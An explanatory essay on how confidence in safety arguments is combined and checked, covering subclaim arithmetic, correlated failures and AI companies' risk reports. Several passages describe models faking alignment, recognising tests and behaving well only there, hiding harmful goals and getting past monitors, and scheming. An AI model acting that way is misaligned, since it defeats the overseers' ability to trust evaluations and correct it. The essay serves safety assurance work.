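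Partitioned subclaims each cover a different part of the problem. Suppose that 60% of the concern about a system comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the right calculation if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. It overstates confidence if the system will face all three and must survive each one. For example, if twenty independent subclaims each have a 95% chance of being true, their average is 95%, but the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%.

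Subclaims are contained when one line of evidence covers everything the others cover, so the others add nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except as a cautious limit when they can't show that lines of evidence are independent.

Diverse subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways. Engineers might be 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods miss different things independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Multiplying doubts is the only rule in the table that can produce more confidence than the strongest subclaim, so a case for very high confidence will probably depend on it somewhere.

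### Diverse evidence that fails together

Even in this small example, it is easy to combine doubts incorrectly. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that engineers are 90% confident in the side claim that the two methods are diverse enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This assumes zero confidence if the methods turn out to overlap, although the tests would still count for something. If the engineers would fall back on the 95% in that case, the right figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

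The rule is also too optimistic because multiplying the doubts counts the engineers' initial confidence twice. Suppose they were 80% confident that the code was clean before seeing any evidence, and that testing alone would raise this to 95% and static analysis alone to 90%. If the two results are independent once we know whether the code is clean, Bayes' rule gives 97.7% for both together. That leaves a doubt of 2.3%, while multiplying the separate doubts of 5% and 10% gives only 0.5%.

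Failures that share a cause can raise the risk much more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

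Even slight dependence between failures can remove most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose that some condition defeats all ten techniques and has a 1% chance of occurring, while the rest of their failures are independent. Each technique still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing the techniques one at a time would not reveal the shared condition. But the chance that all ten fail is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if all their failures were independent. Similarly, in the example with 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, a 2% chance of a flaw that invalidates all three subclaims lowers the combined confidence from 99.7% to about 97.8%.

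Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by checking seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. Three of the cheapest techniques were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three might fail if models learn to fake good behaviour early in training, if checking work is about as hard as doing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. They judged that six of the seven techniques might fail in that last way.

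Debate and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a network, complemented each other much better. Poor generalisation was the only one of the seven conditions to which the two researchers judged both techniques vulnerable. They call these judgements exploratory. A list of shared weaknesses doesn't give the probability that techniques fail together, but it does show which side claim a developer would have to defend before multiplying the doubts about each technique.

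A single piece of evidence can also contain dependencies that are easy to miss. Software testing requires a test oracle, a source of the expected answer for each test. The software and the oracle both come from the same specification. In a model with made-up probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby show how a wrong specification could lower the chance that the software is correct from 99% to 50%, and the chance that the oracle is correct from 95% to 2%. The tests are therefore least reliable when the software is most likely to be wrong. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, which represents the dependencies explicitly.

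### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should calculate confidence this way. In a 2016 review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce.

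One method calculated how well the evidence supported the claim that a system's 21 hazards were all under control, and gave 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence on one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence. The figure fell only to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable by the method's standard, because good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. When they relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, support dropped to 0.08.

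Another method included the assessors' confidence that their list of hazards was complete. Lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A third method rated the people who compiled the hazard list by whether they worked independently and had records of training and competence, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could get top marks.

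Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject most of these arguments before the calculation starts. If assessors have almost no confidence in a subclaim, they can't accept it as true, so the logical check fails. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side claim, so doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete lowers the result proportionally. If assessors are 90% confident that the listed hazards are controlled and 85% confident that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%.

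This answers the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. Twenty subclaims at 95% would probably all pass the logical check, and the averaging rule would still give 95% for an argument that is more likely than not to contain a false subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby also dismiss the objection that the average depends on how hazards are divided. In one example, splitting a strong subclaim into ten raises the average from 72.5% to 90.9%, but they consider this contrived because each smaller subclaim would have less evidence behind it. A simpler answer is to split the original subclaim's weight among the ten parts, which leaves the average unchanged, but then the result depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

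Graydon and Holloway's deeper criticism is that they found no strong empirical evidence that any of these methods works. One team had tested its method on 31 students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of its method. Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether low figures predict accidents.

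Barrett and colleagues addressed the first of these with a procedure in which language models, instead of a panel of experts, estimate the probabilities. This can make the figures easier to reproduce, but reproducible figures can still be inaccurate, since a procedure that always answered "medium" would also be perfectly reproducible. If the simulated experts are copies of one model, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

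Refusing to use numbers has risks, but so does relying on them. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

### When the argument itself is wrong

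Even a sound calculation can depend on a mistaken theory, a missed hazard or an error in the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for including this possibility:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk we would estimate without the argument. Suppose that a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. We are 99% confident in the case, and without it we would have put the risk at one in a hundred. Then

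R = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developers refined their analysis until it gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change. They would have to make the argument itself more trustworthy or lower the risk that remains if it fails, for example with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same reasoning.

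Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument gives an extremely small probability for a risk, the chance that the argument is flawed is usually much larger than that probability. They were writing about low-probability, high-stakes risks in general, and used the safety of particle colliders as an example.

A safety claim can still be true if the argument for it fails. We then return to our earlier estimate of the risk, which need not be disastrous. If there is a 17% chance that all seven components of the cyber fragment hold, and a 50% chance that the developers would meet the seven-day limit even if a component fails, the probability that they meet it is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 59%.

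### Long products that come out too low

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At about 50% for each stage, the chance of passing all six was about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

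Yudkowsky's chief objection, reproduced in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that each stage's probability must be conditional on success at every earlier stage. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. Even people who know this find it hard to adjust enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. If the right probability for each of the six stages had been 80%, the overall probability would have been 26%.

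People may also avoid high probabilities because they have learned to fear overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination, or roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Someone who thinks 90% sounds overconfident can make the total as low as they like by adding stages.

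Defenders of multiplying many probabilities together reply that the formula is true. The chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. They say the mistakes are ignoring these conditions and including stages that the outcome doesn't need. They also warn of the opposite error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the chance of each, and adds them up to a total that is far too high.

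Underestimating probabilities in a safety case can make the risk look too large or too small. If a system is safe only when twenty subclaims are true, underestimating their probabilities makes the developers too cautious. But many arguments about AI risk multiply the probabilities of the stages of a disaster. The model must have harmful goals, hide them during testing, get past the monitors and then find a way to do great damage. Underestimating the probabilities of these stages makes the risk look too small. A model that has hidden its goals throughout testing is probably better than average at getting past monitors, so the chance of the third stage given the first two may be much higher than it first seems. Multiplying the doubts about diverse subclaims is the same kind of calculation, because it treats a wrong conclusion as the result of several separate failures.

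### The growth laws applied to arguments

The laws for how error grows in world models and imitators have rough counterparts in how doubt grows in an argument. This is only an analogy, because the theorems are about systems that act step by step, and doubt is a matter of what a person believes.

Suppose a yes-or-no claim depends on all of H steps holding, and the doubt in each step, given that the earlier ones hold, is at most ε. The total doubt is then at most εH, like the linear bound on the chance of a single catastrophe. Once one step fails, the later steps make no difference, because the claim has already lost its support.

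The quadratic law applies when harm builds up after a failure. For example, a company might review a deployed system every week, with each review taking the last one's conclusions as given. Each review has a chance ε = 0.1% of missing a dangerous change, after which the system does one unit of harm that week and every later week. Adding up the possible harm from each week gives an average total of at most εH(H + 1)/2 over H weeks, which is about 5 units over 100 weeks and 125 over 500.

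If the company also did a review from scratch every ten weeks, and that review always found earlier mistakes, one missed change could do at most ten units of harm. The expected total harm would then grow linearly, to at most 1 unit over 100 weeks and 5 over 500. This case corresponds to one where a demonstrator can recover from a learner's mistakes. The reviews from scratch would not make it any more certain that no weekly review will ever miss a dangerous change. The doubt about that claim would still be 9.5% over 100 weeks.

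Safety cases can also have a problem like covariate shift. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of dangerous requests when tested separately. The second filter receives only the requests the first one missed, which may be unusually well disguised. If it catches only half of them, 5% of dangerous requests get through instead of the 1% that the separate tests suggest. The developers need to test the second filter on the first one's misses, just as an imitator needs training on the states it reaches itself.

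### How companies argue for safety now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed such arguments released by an AI company. Its section on misalignment sets out eight main claims, many of which state probabilities in words. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "unlikely" given an alignment assessment, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training processes, and "somewhat unlikely" given an examination of the real training process.

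The conclusion is stated with more confidence than any of the four subclaims, so the argument depends on the subclaims being diverse. If "unlikely" meant 10% and "somewhat unlikely" meant 30%, multiplying the four doubts would give about 0.1%. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models misleading. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A 2% chance of a problem that undermines all four lines of evidence would raise the doubt to at least 2%, which is twenty times the product.

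A further claim is that harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Combining this with "very unlikely" would give a lower risk estimate than either claim alone. The combination is sound only if the developers judge the safeguards against a model that has already escaped notice, which is harder to guard against than an average one.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the success of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked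 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. Their agreement depends largely on one branch of the tree, and that branch weakens as models become more capable. The conclusion would then depend on the other branches, which the reviewers don't think are strong enough to support it.

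METR reached similar verdicts on automated research, where the concern is that AI systems could speed up dangerous developments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from this source was very low. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. It agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

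One AI safety researcher expects the gap between such reports and a high-assurance safety case to remain. He counts a case as high-assurance if, for example, it shows that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. If leading companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, he thinks there is a less than 20% chance that they will make such a case. His main reasons are that it is hard to protect models from theft by the most capable states and to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals.

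In an optimistic case that he considers only about 15% likely, favourable evidence lowers the probability of scheming to around 3%. Getting the risk down to 0.25% would take another argument that cuts it twelvefold. The obvious candidate is an argument that the company could control the model even if it were scheming. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction this way and remain competitive. He also doubts that a company would stop development because it couldn't complete the case, so he prefers work that estimates the risk and could produce clear evidence of danger.

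Feakins and colleagues object that AI companies and researchers have mostly used safety cases to try to justify finished models by showing that tests found nothing wrong with them. In industries such as aerospace, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, and they use it to record the decisions that made the system safer. Starting the case earlier can change the system as well as the argument, for example by leading developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to reject a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor.
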